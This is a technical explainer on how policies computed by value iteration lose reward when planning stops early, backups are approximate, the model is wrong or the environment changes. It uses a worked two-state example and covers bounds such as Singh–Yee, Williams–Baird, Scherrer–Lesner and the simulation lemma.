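# How approximately planned policies behave when the model is wrong or the environment changes

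## Planning in a model and acting in a different environment

Planning under uncertainty is the problem of choosing actions one after another when each action affects both the immediate payoff and the next situation. A planner is a program that works out this problem in advance, using a mathematical model of the environment. It produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The policy then runs in the real environment, which the model only approximates.

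Dynamic programming dates from the early 1950s. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, had in mind problems such as running a production line, scheduling patients at a clinic and deciding when to replace factory machinery. The classical approach was to compare every possible sequence of decisions, which is virtually impossible when outcomes depend partly on chance. Bellman argued that a rule for choosing the next decision from the current state is enough.

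His method finds the best policy for the model if the computation finishes without error. In practice, the computation usually stops early, often with some error at each step, and the environment differs from the model. Each of these problems can reduce the reward the policy earns. The size of the reduction is determined partly by proof and partly by measurement.

### Markov decision processes

*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) describes the standard setting as a daily routine. Once a day, someone observes which of finitely many states a system is in and picks an action from a finite set. The action brings an immediate income, or reward, and the system moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Income that arrives $n$ days later is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The states,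 actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that earlier history has no influence once the current state is known.

The value of a policy $\pi$ in a state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots \mid \text{start in } s\,\right],$$

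where $R_n$ is the reward that arrives $n$ steps after the start.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, interprets the discount factor $\gamma$ as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps the sum of rewards finite. The discount factor also determines the range of possible values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) assumes, every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. This upper bound is the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$. No policy can lose more than this, so a theorem that bounds the loss by 40 is vacuous at that discount factor.

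$V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves from state $s$. At least one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state achieves this value in every state.

From here on, the planner computes a policy $\pi$ in one MDP, the model $\hat M$, and the policy acts in another, the true environment $M$. The performance loss of $\pi$ is $V^* - V^\pi$, with both values taken in $M$, not in $\hat M$.

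### A two-state example

The loss is easy to calculate exactly in a small MDP. In state A, the agent can choose "Safe" or "Risky". Safe gives a reward of 0.6 and keeps the system in A. Risky gives a reward of 1, but with probability $p$ it moves the system permanently to a state F, where the reward is always 0; otherwise the system stays in A. The discount factor is 0.9.

Since F offers no choice, only two policies matter. Always-safe is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$ from A. Always-risky has a value $v$ that satisfies $v = 1 + 0.9(1-p)v$: the reward now, plus the discounted value of being in A again if the system survives. Solving gives

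$$v = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9(1-p)}.$$

The two policies tie where this equals 6, at $p = 2/27$, or about 0.074.

| $p$ | Always-safe | Always-risky | Best action | Loss from the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | risky | 4 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 6.897 | risky | 0.897 |
| 0.074 | 6 | 6 | tie | 0 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 5.263 | safe | 0.737 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 3.571 | safe | 2.429 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | safe | 5 |

Such problems date back to the beginning of the theory, when Bellman discussed a machine that can be used in either of two gold mines. Each use either extracts a fixed fraction of the mine's gold or breaks the machine beyond repair, and the odds differ between the mines. The best rule in this problem is to pick the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. Bellman warned that Karlin and Shapiro had a counterexample to this appealing rule in more complicated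 processes.

### Bellman backups and why they converge

With two states a planner can solve the equations directly. Larger problems call for iteration. The planner starts from any guess $V_0$ and repeatedly applies the update

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \right].$$

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this update by its common name, a Bellman backup. It uses the values of the possible next states to update the value of the state before them. Repeating the backup is called value iteration. Value iteration needs the transition probabilities $P$ as an input, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it among the methods that require a known model.

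Value iteration works because a backup brings any two value functions closer together. Take two of them, $U$ and $V$, and let $D$ be their largest gap in any state. Now back both up and compare the scores they give to one action in one state. The reward is the same on both sides, so it cancels. What remains is $\gamma$ times the difference between the average of $U$ and the average of $V$ over the same next states. Since no single gap exceeds $D$, the average gap cannot either, and the two scores differ by at most $\gamma D$. If every action's score differs by at most $\gamma D$, then so does the highest score. Writing $T$ for the backup and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ for the largest gap over states,

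$$\|TU - TV\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|U - V\|_\infty.$$

Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. The optimal value function $V^*$ is the only function that a backup leaves unchanged, so setting $U = V_k$ and $V = V^*$ shows that each backup reduces the error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. After $k$ backups the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error, a result that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits to Denardo in 1967. Guaranteeing a thousandfold reduction takes more backups as $\gamma$ approaches 1, from 66 at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 688 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

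The cancellation in this argument requires both sides to use the same rewards and transition probabilities. Backups in $\hat M$ therefore converge to the optimal values of $\hat M$, even if these differ from those of $M$, and more computation does not correct errors in the model.

The planner turns values into behaviour by looking one step ahead. The greedy policy for a value function $V$ picks, in each state, the action that maximises the bracket in the backup formula with $V$ in place of $V_k$. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves that a policy that is greedy for $V^*$ is optimal. A policy that is greedy for a rough approximation of $V^*$ may be optimal too, because it depends only on which action scores highest. Kaelbling and colleagues noted that the greedy policy often becomes optimal long before the values converge.

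### Four sources of loss

Stopping early, or truncation, is the most familiar source of loss. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) observed in *CertRL* that real runs almost always end at a fixed cutoff or once the values change by less than some threshold. In the example, suppose $p = 0.10$ both in the model and in reality, so that safe is the right action, and start from $V_0 = 0$. With eight backups or fewer, the greedy policy takes the risky action and loses 0.737, because the short horizon leaves out too much of the loss from falling into F. The ninth backup changes the choice to safe. The policy is then optimal, even though the estimated value of A is only 4.47, well short of 6. Theorems that bound the loss from the error in $V_k$ must cover cases both before and after this switch.

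Backup error is the second source. A problem with billions of states does not fit in a table, so the planner fits a function, often a neural network, to approximate the result of each backup. The symbol $\delta$ stands for the largest error in any one backup. Small errors can build up when they are always in the same direction. If $p$ is still 0.10 and every backup comes out 0.08 too low in A and 0.08 too high in F, then after many rounds the estimated value of F is 0.8, although its true value is 0, and the estimate for A has fallen from 6 to about 5.2. The greedy policy now takes the risky action, and the resulting loss of 0.737 is about nine times the error in a single backup. Errors of 0.07 in the same directions would have caused no loss.

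A wrong model can lead to a poor policy even when the planner computes exactly. A common way to build $\hat M$, described by Chi and colleagues, is to try each action in each state $N$ times and use the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities. Suppose that the true $p$ is 0.10 and that the planner has 20 trials of the risky action. With probability 0.39, at most one trial ends in a fall, so the estimate is 0.05 or 0 and the planner chooses the risky action. If the estimate is 0.05, the planner predicts a value of 6.897, but the policy's true value is 5.263. The disappointment is 1.634, while the performance loss is 0.737 because the optimal value is 6.

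The usual measure of model error adds up the absolute differences between true and modelled next-state probabilities and takes the worst case over states and actions:

$$\varepsilon_T = \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \left| P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a) \right|.$$

This is the L1 distance, twice the quantity that statisticians call total variation distance. A model with $p = 0.05$ in a world with $p = 0.10$ has $\varepsilon_T = 0.10$. The number is a poor guide to the loss in any one case. A model with 0.01 where the truth is 0.07 has a larger error, 0.12, and costs nothing, because risky is the best action either way. A model with 0.07 where the truth is 0.08 has an error of only 0.02 and costs 0.186, because the two values lie on opposite sides of the switch at 0.074. (A planner can also guard against a whole set of models at once, by backing up with the worst transition probabilities in the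 set.)

The last source is change after planning. If $p$ was 0.05 when engineers collected their data but rises to 0.10 once the policy is in service, perhaps through wear, the policy's loss evaluated in A is 0.737 from then on. The loss is calculated in the same way as for model error, but the remedy is different, because more data from before the change would only confirm the old figure. Kaelbling and colleagues assumed stationarity, meaning that the probabilities stay fixed. They admitted in a footnote that this "may be disappointing", since changing environments are one of the reasons for building learning systems, and they found very little theory on the subject in 1996. Change can also do harm that is hard to see. If $p$ falls from 0.10 to 0.05, an always-safe policy earns the same as before, but its loss rises from 0 to 0.897.

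Proofs often add the losses from the four sources. The sum is a valid upper bound, but the true losses need not add. Suppose $p = 0.10$ in the model and $p = 0.05$ in the world. A planner that runs to convergence in this pessimistic model picks safe and loses 0.897, while one that stops after eight backups picks risky, which happens to be right, and loses nothing.

### Two senses of distribution shift

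Researchers use "distribution shift" for two different things, either of which can occur without the other. One is a change in the transition probabilities themselves, as when $p$ goes from 0.05 to 0.10.

In the other sense the environment stays exactly as it was, and the mismatch lies between the states in the data and the states that the new policy visits. A convenient way to describe where a policy goes is its discounted occupancy distribution, which Chi and colleagues define for pairs of states and actions. For states alone it is

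$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s),$$

the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state. Starting from A, always-safe spends all of its time there. Always-risky, at $p = 0.10$, spends 53% of its discounted time in A and 47% in F.

Now suppose that engineers have records only from an always-safe policy and fit a value function to them. The fitted function gives A its correct value of 6. It has no data on F, and it happens to assign F a value of 2. Measured on the records, the error is zero. But the greedy policy has to score the risky action too, and that score includes the invented value of F:

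$$1 + 0.9\,(0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 2) = 6.04.$$

Safe scores 6, so the greedy policy takes the risky action, even though the planner uses the exact value of $p$. Any value for F above about 1.56 would have led to the same choice. The new policy then spends almost half of its discounted time in the one state where the fitted function was wrong. A test on the old records could not have detected the problem.

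A change in the first sense may not affect which states the system visits. Under the always-safe policy, the system stays in A whatever the value of $p$, so its data look the same before and after $p$ changes. Below, "a change in the transition probabilities" means the first sense, and "a mismatch between the data and the visited states" means the second.

### Theorems, experiments and field evidence

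A theorem covers every MDP that meets its assumptions. Vajjha and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks each logical step, to verify that value iteration converges. Their proof assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards are fully known, and checking the proof cannot show that a given aircraft or patient satisfies that assumption. In a controlled experiment on a small problem, the experimenter knows $M$, can compute $V^*$, and can see whether a bound of 5 corresponds to a true loss of 5 or of 0.05, but the result holds only for the problems tested. Field evidence includes the effects of errors that nobody thought to model. However, $V^*$ is unknown outside the laboratory, so a field study can compare a policy with the practice it replaced but can rarely measure how far either falls short of the best.

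## Proofs about stopping early when the model is right

When the model is exact, only truncation and backup error remain of the four sources of loss. One inequality bounds the loss from both, and its proof shows why it often overestimates that loss.

### From wrong values to lost reward

A 1987 result by Bertsekas shows that a slightly wrong value function cannot produce arbitrarily bad behaviour. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) introduced this result to machine learning researchers and slightly tightened the bound. Singh and Yee addressed the question because learning programs had begun to fit functions to values.

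Let $V$ be any estimate of the optimal values, and let $D$ be its largest error in any state. The greedy policy scores each action by adding an exact reward to discounted estimates from $V$, so each score is off by at most $\gamma D$. In the worst case, the best action's score is $\gamma D$ too low and another action's score is $\gamma D$ too high. The action the greedy policy picks can therefore be as much as $2\gamma D$ worse than the best one.

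This is the cost of a single wrong choice with perfect behaviour afterwards. The greedy policy may make an equally costly choice at the next step and at every step after it. With discounting, the costs add up to at most $2\gamma D\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots)$, so

$$\|V^* - V^\pi\|_\infty \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \|V^* - V\|_\infty.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ therefore comes from acting: the policy can repeat its mistake for ever.

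In the two-state example with $p = 0.10$ and $V_0 = 0$, eight backups give A an estimated value of 4.288, which is 1.712 below the true value of 6. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 18 times this error, or 30.8. The true loss is 0.737.

Most of the gap between these numbers arises because the errors partly cancel. Both actions usually lead back to A, so the low estimate of A reduces both scores, safe's by 1.541 and risky's by 1.387. The difference, 0.154, slightly exceeds safe's true advantage of 0.14, so risky scores higher. The bound must also cover errors in opposite directions, which could outweigh an advantage of up to 3.08. It also allows for the mistake recurring at every step forever, whereas the risky policy soon reaches F, where there are no choices left to make.

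### How errors build up during planning

The other half of the argument bounds the distance from $V_k$ to $V^*$. Each backup multiplies the distance by at most $\gamma$ and then adds an error of at most $\delta$. After $k$ backups the latest error counts in full, the one before it has shrunk by a factor of $\gamma$, the one before that by $\gamma^2$, and so on:

$$\|V^* - V_k\|_\infty \le \gamma^k \|V^* - V_0\|_\infty + \delta\,(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1}).$$

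The sum in brackets is less than $1/(1-\gamma)$. This second factor comes from planning, before the policy has taken a single action. Putting the two halves together gives a bound for the policy $\pi$ that is greedy for $V_k$:

$$\|V^* - V^{\pi}\|_\infty \le \frac{2\gamma^{k+1}}{1-\gamma}\,\|V^* - V_0\|_\infty + \frac{2\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, prove this as a special case of a more general theorem. The first term is the loss from truncation, and it contains one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because truncation makes the values wrong only once. Backup errors arise in every round of planning and can then worsen the policy's choice of action at every step, so their term contains the factor twice.

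The truncation term is an a priori bound, meaning that a planner can compute it before it starts. In the example, the bound is 46.5 after eight exact backups, which is vacuous. Any bound below 0.737 would prove that the planner has found the better of the two policies. The truncation term first falls below 0.737 after 48 backups, although the policy is already optimal after nine. The count of 48 also relies on the true distance from $V_0$ to $V^*$, which is 6. A planner that knows only that values lie between 0 and 10 would need 53 backups.

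The backup-error term is $180\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, so this term alone makes the bound vacuous once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.056. It does not shrink as $k$ grows. With $\delta = 0.01$ it equals 1.8, and the truncation term falls below that after 39 backups. Further iteration after that point cannot halve the total.

Tomar, Efroni and Ghavamzadeh (2020), in *Multi-step Greedy Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used this fact to divide up a fixed budget of data. Their algorithms solve a series of problems with shorter horizons, and more rounds leave fewer samples, and so more error, for each. They argued for stopping roughly where the shrinking term meets the constant one. Since nobody knows $\delta$ in advance, they chose a target for the shrinking factor instead. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a target of 0.1 required about 4 rounds when each round covered most of the horizon, and about 115 when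 each covered much less. (Their bound measures errors on average over states and not in the worst state.)

### Stopping tests

A planner can get a much tighter error bound than the a priori one by measuring how much each backup changes its values. Suppose one exact backup changes no value by more than $\varepsilon$. The next backup then changes no value by more than $\gamma\varepsilon$, the one after that by at most $\gamma^2\varepsilon$, and so on. The remaining changes add up to at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the optimal values lie within that distance of the latest ones.

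The same reasoning applies to the greedy policy's own value. Imagine starting from the values before the last backup and backing up repeatedly with only the actions that are greedy for them. The first such backup produces the same numbers as the ordinary one, because the greedy actions are the ones that attained the maximum. The later changes again add up to at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. So $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ both lie within $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the same function, and the loss is at most

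$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound comes from *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (Williams and Baird, 1994). It covers the policy that is greedy for the values before the last backup. It also covers the policy that is greedy for the values after it, because the next backup would change those values even less. In the example, the eighth backup raises A by 0.229, which gives a bound of 4.12. This bound is no longer vacuous, though it is still more than five times the true loss.

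A second test uses the cancellation seen earlier. If a backup raises every state's value by the same amount, every later backup will also raise all the values equally, so the ranking of the actions is already final. The test therefore measures the span of the change, which is the largest change in any state minus the smallest. *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, 2007) attributes the test to Puterman and states that it guarantees a loss of at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the span.

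If the last update changed each state's value by between $m$ and $M$, then further updates add a total of between $\gamma m/(1-\gamma)$ and $\gamma M/(1-\gamma)$ to each value, whether they converge to the optimal values or to the greedy policy's values. In every state, these two values therefore differ by at most $\gamma(M-m)/(1-\gamma)$.

The span is never more than twice the largest change, so this test is never worse than the first, and it can be far better. Adding 1 to every reward alters no decision, but it adds $\gamma^{k-1}$ to the $k$-th change in every state. The first test then takes longer to pass, while the span stays the same. In the example, the value of F never changes, so the span equals the change in A, which halves the bound to 2.06.

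Interval iteration gets a guarantee by running value iteration twice, once from a guess that is certainly too low, such as 0, and once from a guess that is certainly too high, such as $1/(1-\gamma)$. If one function is at least as high as another in every state, it remains so after both are backed up. The low sequence therefore stays below $V^*$ and the high one stays above it, and each backup multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$. If rewards are non-negative, a low sequence that starts at 0 also never falls, so its greedy policy earns at least the low values and loses at most the gap.

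| Method | Bound on the loss after 8 backups | Backups until the bound is below 0.737 |
|---|---|---|
| Span of the last change | 2.06 | 16 |
| Size of the last change | 4.12 | 23 |
| Interval iteration from 0 and 10 | 4.30 | 25 on each side |
| A priori bound | 46.5 | 48 |

With discounting, then, interval iteration has little to offer in this example: it costs twice as much per round and finishes later.

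All of these guarantees assume exact backups. In the earlier case, where every backup has a constant error of 0.08, the values settle and the last change shrinks towards zero. Either test on that change then passes, but the greedy policy takes the wrong action. Adding $\delta$ to the observed change before applying the bound of Williams and Baird makes the bound valid again. It is then $18 \times 0.08 = 1.44$, about twice the true loss. The general bound, which also covers values that never settle, is 14.4.

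The better figure applies only because the values converged. Scherrer points out that value iteration with errors is not guaranteed to converge in general. One exception, which he credits to Gordon, is a class of approximations called averagers. Averagers include sorting states into groups and giving each group a single value.

### Without discounting

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows without limit, and at $\gamma = 1$ neither test on the last change guarantees anything. Suppose that in state S the agent can either take a certain reward of 0.5 and finish, or move to state W. Each step in W has a 0.001 chance of giving a reward of 1 and ending the process. Otherwise the agent stays in W and receives nothing. Waiting does not reduce the reward, so W has value 1 and the agent should move there.

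Value iteration here starts from 0 and stops once no value changes by more than 0.001. The first backup raises S by 0.5 and W by 0.001. The second leaves S unchanged and raises W by 0.000999, so the planner stops. It now estimates W at about 0.002 and takes the sure 0.5, although W is worth 1. The estimate of W needs 693 backups to pass 0.5. The last change was tiny because progress was slow, and the stopping test cannot distinguish slow progress from near convergence. Verification software that computes failure probabilities has stopped too early for the same reason.

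Interval iteration's second sequence is worth the extra computation here. After two backups, the high guess for W is still at its starting value of 1, so the planner can only bound W's value between 0.002 and 1. It therefore continues, and takes 6,905 backups to bring the gap down to 0.001.

Without discounting, the method still needs a preparation step. Suppose the agent is in a state where it can either collect 0.5 and finish, or pause with no penalty and choose again. If the high guess for this state is 1, pausing scores 1 at every backup, so the guess never falls to the true value of 0.5. The software has to find such loops beforehand and merge each one into a single state that the agent can't loop in.

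### Are the constants tight?

The constant $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which multiplies the error in the values, cannot be improved in a bound that holds for all MDPs, and neither can the constants in the combined bound. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) remark that $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is quite likely loose, which is true in the running example and probably in most problems.

The proof for backup errors uses a chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Scherrer and Lesner took the chain from a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, who had used it for policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. According to Scherrer and Lesner, nobody had yet made the argument for value iteration.

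In the chain, state 1 is a resting place with reward 0. In every other state the agent can move one place down for nothing or stay where it is and pay a penalty. Moving is always right, and every optimal value is 0. (The rewards here are zero or negative, but adding a constant to all of them changes nothing of substance.)

The planner starts from the correct values, but its first backup is $\delta$ too low in state 1 and $\delta$ too high in state 2. In state 2, moving leads to state 1, whose value is now too low, and staying leads back to state 2, whose value is too high. The two actions therefore tie if the penalty for staying is $2\gamma\delta$. A planner that breaks the tie by staying will stay forever and lose $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, the most that this section's first inequality allows for an error of $\delta$ in the values.

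The second backup makes the same pair of errors one place further along, in states 2 and 3. These add to the old errors, which the backup has just passed up the chain. The errors therefore grow to $\delta(1+\gamma)$, then to $\delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2)$, and so on towards $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The penalties increase along the chain so that each new state ends in a tie, and in the limit the loss reaches the full $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$.

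A similar construction shows that the truncation term is also tight, even when every backup is exact. Let the agent stand at the entrance to a corridor where walking gives zero reward and all optimal values are 0. The initial guess $V_0$ is $D$ too high for the room $k$ steps in and $D$ too low everywhere else. After $k$ backups, acting greedily at the entrance amounts to planning $k+1$ steps ahead. Over that horizon, an agent that starts walking now overshoots the overvalued room by one step, while one that first waits a step ends in it. Waiting therefore looks worthwhile for any penalty up to $2\gamma^{k+1}D$. Because the policy depends only on the current state, the agent waits at every step, and at the largest such penalty it loses $2\gamma^{k+1}D/(1-\gamma)$ in total.

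The bound is tight in that no theorem with the same inputs can give a smaller one, but this does not make such losses likely. The chain requires that errors in neighbouring states have opposite signs, that they move by exactly one state per backup, and that ties are broken the wrong way.

### Cycling through recent policies

The corridor also suggests a remedy, since waiting once would have done little harm. Kaelbling and colleagues distinguish two ways to use a plan for a fixed number of steps. The agent can follow the plan, taking the best action with $h$ steps to go, then the best with $h-1$, and so on. Or it can take the best action for $h$ steps to go every time, which engineers call receding-horizon control. A policy that is greedy for $V_k$ is of the second kind, but the value computed for it is for a plan of the first kind, in which later steps use the policies from earlier backups.

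Scherrer and Lesner proposed following the plan more closely. The agent takes its first action from the latest policy, the next from the policy before it, and so on through the last $m$ policies, and then starts again. The behaviour departs from the plan only once in every $m$ steps, at the restart. This replaces one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $1/(1-\gamma^m)$, and after many backups the bound becomes

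$$\frac{2\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this bound is $180\delta$ for $m = 1$, about $95\delta$ for $m = 2$ and about $28\delta$ for $m = 10$, and it never falls below $18\delta$. Scherrer and Lesner suggest setting $m$ to about the effective horizon, which gives most of the improvement but requires enough memory to store $m$ policies.

In the chain, cycling through just two policies removes the problem. The latest policy stays in one state and incurs the penalty there, but the previous policy leaves it, so the agent incurs the penalty only once. The loss falls from nearly $180\delta$ to nearly $18\delta$. An earlier version of the work, *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012), concluded that finding a near-optimal policy of this kind is no harder than estimating the value of one fixed policy.

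It is surprising that changing policies helps, since there is always an optimal policy that never changes. Cycling between policies improves the guarantee, but a better guarantee does not always mean more reward. Cycling protects against mistakes that the latest policy would repeat forever, but it brings back old mistakes if the latest policy is right. After nine exact backups in the two-state example, the latest policy is safe, which is optimal, but the one before it is risky. An agent that alternates between them earns 5.535 from A, which is 0.465 less than an agent that keeps the latest policy.

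Scherrer and Lesner conjectured that the improved bounds are also tight. *Non-Stationary Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (2015), which covers a family of algorithms ranging from value iteration to policy iteration, gave a matching lower bound for every cycle length.

### Stopping rules for control systems

In a finite MDP with discounting and exact backups, the change in values from one iteration to the next eventually falls below any positive threshold. Control engineers often work with continuous states, such as positions and speeds, and with costs that have no upper limit. There the values may converge in each state while the largest change over all states never becomes small, so value iteration may never stop. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2026) studies when it does stop and how good the final policy is. The paper considers deterministic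 systems and allows $\gamma$ to equal 1.

The planner in this setting minimises cost and stops once the last change is below a threshold everywhere in a chosen region. The threshold can be a constant $\theta$, shrink with each iteration $i$, as $\gamma^i\theta$ does, or vary from state to state. The state-dependent threshold is $\theta\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ measures how far the state $x$ is from the target, so it is loose far from the target and strict close to it.

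Their main assumptions are that every step spent away from the target adds some cost, that the optimal and computed costs are bounded in terms of the distance from the target, and that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. The first assumption excludes cases like state W above, where waiting was free. If one more step of planning adds almost no cost, the plan must already end near the target, because otherwise that step would have added more. So a small last change is informative again, even without discounting.

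Under these conditions, they prove that value iteration stops after finitely many iterations and that the final policy is stabilising, meaning it brings the system to the target and keeps it there. The strength of this guarantee depends on the threshold. With a constant $\theta$, the system ends up within some distance of the target, and a smaller $\theta$ reduces that distance. With a threshold proportional to $\sigma(x)$, and under somewhat stronger assumptions, the system approaches the target itself at an exponential rate.

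They bound the gap between the final value function and the optimal one in two ways. The first requires a suitable starting guess, such as 0, and also works for constant thresholds. The second adds up the thresholds along the path the system follows. With $\gamma = 1$, a constant threshold makes this sum infinite, but a threshold proportional to $\sigma(x)$ keeps it finite because the thresholds shrink as the system nears the target. Both bounds apply to the computed values and do not directly bound the cost of running the final policy. An earlier paper by the same group addressed that cost for the undiscounted case with a starting guess of 0.

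Their numerical example has two state variables. An input $u$ adds $u$ to the first and $u^3$ to the second, and the planner works on a grid of 501 by 501 points. The number of iterations before stopping was as follows:

| Threshold | $\theta = 0.1$ | $\theta = 0.01$ | $\theta = 0.001$ | Behaviour guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | 14 | 16 | 19 | ends near the target |
| $\gamma^i\theta$ | 15 | 17 | 20 | ends near the target |
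| $\theta\sigma(x)$ | 8 | 32 | 38 | exponential approach |
| $\gamma^i\theta\sigma(x)$ | 8 | 36 | 43 | exponential approach |

Granzotto and colleagues favour the last rule. It gives the stronger kind of stability, and its bound on the values does not worsen with more iterations. They say that it needs few extra calculations. That is fair compared with $\theta\sigma(x)$, but the rule takes more than twice as many iterations as a constant threshold at the two smaller settings of $\theta$.

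The theorems assume that every backup is exact, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's own example violates this assumption because the grid only approximates the continuous system, and the authors take the results as a sign that their findings still hold with such errors. A proof that allows for these errors would first have to address whether the algorithm terminates. If the backup errors alternate in sign, the values can keep oscillating, and a threshold smaller than $\delta$ may never be reached.

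## Proofs about planning with a wrong model

Proofs about the loss from planning in a wrong model $\hat M$ start by bounding the difference between a fixed policy's values in $\hat M$ and in the true model $M$. This is easier than bounding the planning loss itself because the policy doesn't have to be chosen.

### One policy in two environments

A widely used bound of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in a 2002 paper on efficient exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual modern proof, which they take from lecture notes by Nan Jiang. (The original lemma limited the error in each transition probability separately. Later work replaced this with the L1 distance $\varepsilon_T$.)

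Write $\hat V^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in $\hat M$, $\varepsilon_R$ for the largest error in the modelled rewards, and $G$ for the largest gap between $V^\pi$ and $\hat V^\pi$ in any state. The immediate rewards contribute at most $\varepsilon_R$ to the gap. The next-state probabilities contribute more. An L1 distance of $\varepsilon_T$ means that the model has put $\varepsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong states. At worst it has moved this probability from a state worth 0 to one worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which changes the discounted future value by $\gamma\varepsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$. Finally, the next states have gaps of their own, which contribute at most $\gamma G$. So $G \le \varepsilon_R + \gamma\varepsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma)) + \gamma G$, and solving for $G$ gives

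$$\|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi\|_\infty \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the two-state example with 0.05 in the model and 0.10 in reality, the model's rewards are right and $\varepsilon_T = 0.10$, so the bound is 4.5. The actual gap is 1.634 for the always-risky policy and 0 for the always-safe one.

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the lemma becomes vacuous once $\varepsilon_T$ passes 0.22, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ once it passes 0.02. This happens because the recursion adds another $\varepsilon_T/2$ of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1.

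### Counting what still overlaps

Lobel and Parr avoided this double counting by tracking the overlap between the two distributions, which is the smaller of their two probabilities at each state, summed over all states. The overlap equals 1 minus half the L1 distance between the distributions, so the true and modelled next-state distributions overlap by at least $1-\varepsilon_T/2$.

If the policy starts in the same state in both environments, the overlap is initially 1. From any shared state, the two next-state distributions overlap by at least $1-\varepsilon_T/2$, so at least that fraction of the overlap between the processes survives each step. After $t$ steps, the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon_T/2)^t$. With $\varepsilon_T = 0.1$, it is at least 0.36 after 20 steps, so the L1 distance is no more than 1.28. Adding $\varepsilon_T$ at every step would instead give a bound of 2 after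 20 steps, which is the largest possible L1 distance, and 10 after 100 steps.

Where the distributions overlap, the expected rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$. Elsewhere the difference is at most 1. The gap in expected reward at step $t$ is therefore at most $1 - (1-\varepsilon_R)(1-\varepsilon_T/2)^t$, and the discounted sum over all steps is

$$\|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi\|_\infty \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}.$$

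This bound is 3.10 in the example instead of 4.5, and it never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. For very small errors the two bounds agree, because the old lemma is the linear approximation to the new one. The difference grows with the horizon. Lobel and Parr also treated undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps. For 100 steps at $\varepsilon_T = 0.1$, their bound is 80, while the old argument gives 247.5, which is above the maximum possible value of 100.

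Their proof that no smaller bound is possible uses two environments with two states each. In the first, the agent never leaves its starting state, and each step gives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The second is the same except that the good state's reward is lower by $\varepsilon_R$ and each step there leads to the bad state with probability $\varepsilon_T/2$. With correct rewards ($\varepsilon_R = 0$) and $\varepsilon_T = 0.1$, the two environments match the running example under the always-risky policy at $p = 0$ and $p = 0.05$. The policy's values are 10 and 6.897, and the difference of 3.103 equals the bound.

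Lobel and Parr interpret the transition error as a change in the discount factor. Discounting at 0.9 has the same effect as a 0.1 chance that the process ends at each step. In the second environment, that chance is 0.145. The same $\varepsilon_T$ causes a gap of only 1.634 between $p = 0.05$ and $p = 0.10$ because both processes already tend to end early, so there is less future reward to misjudge.

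### From prediction error to lost reward

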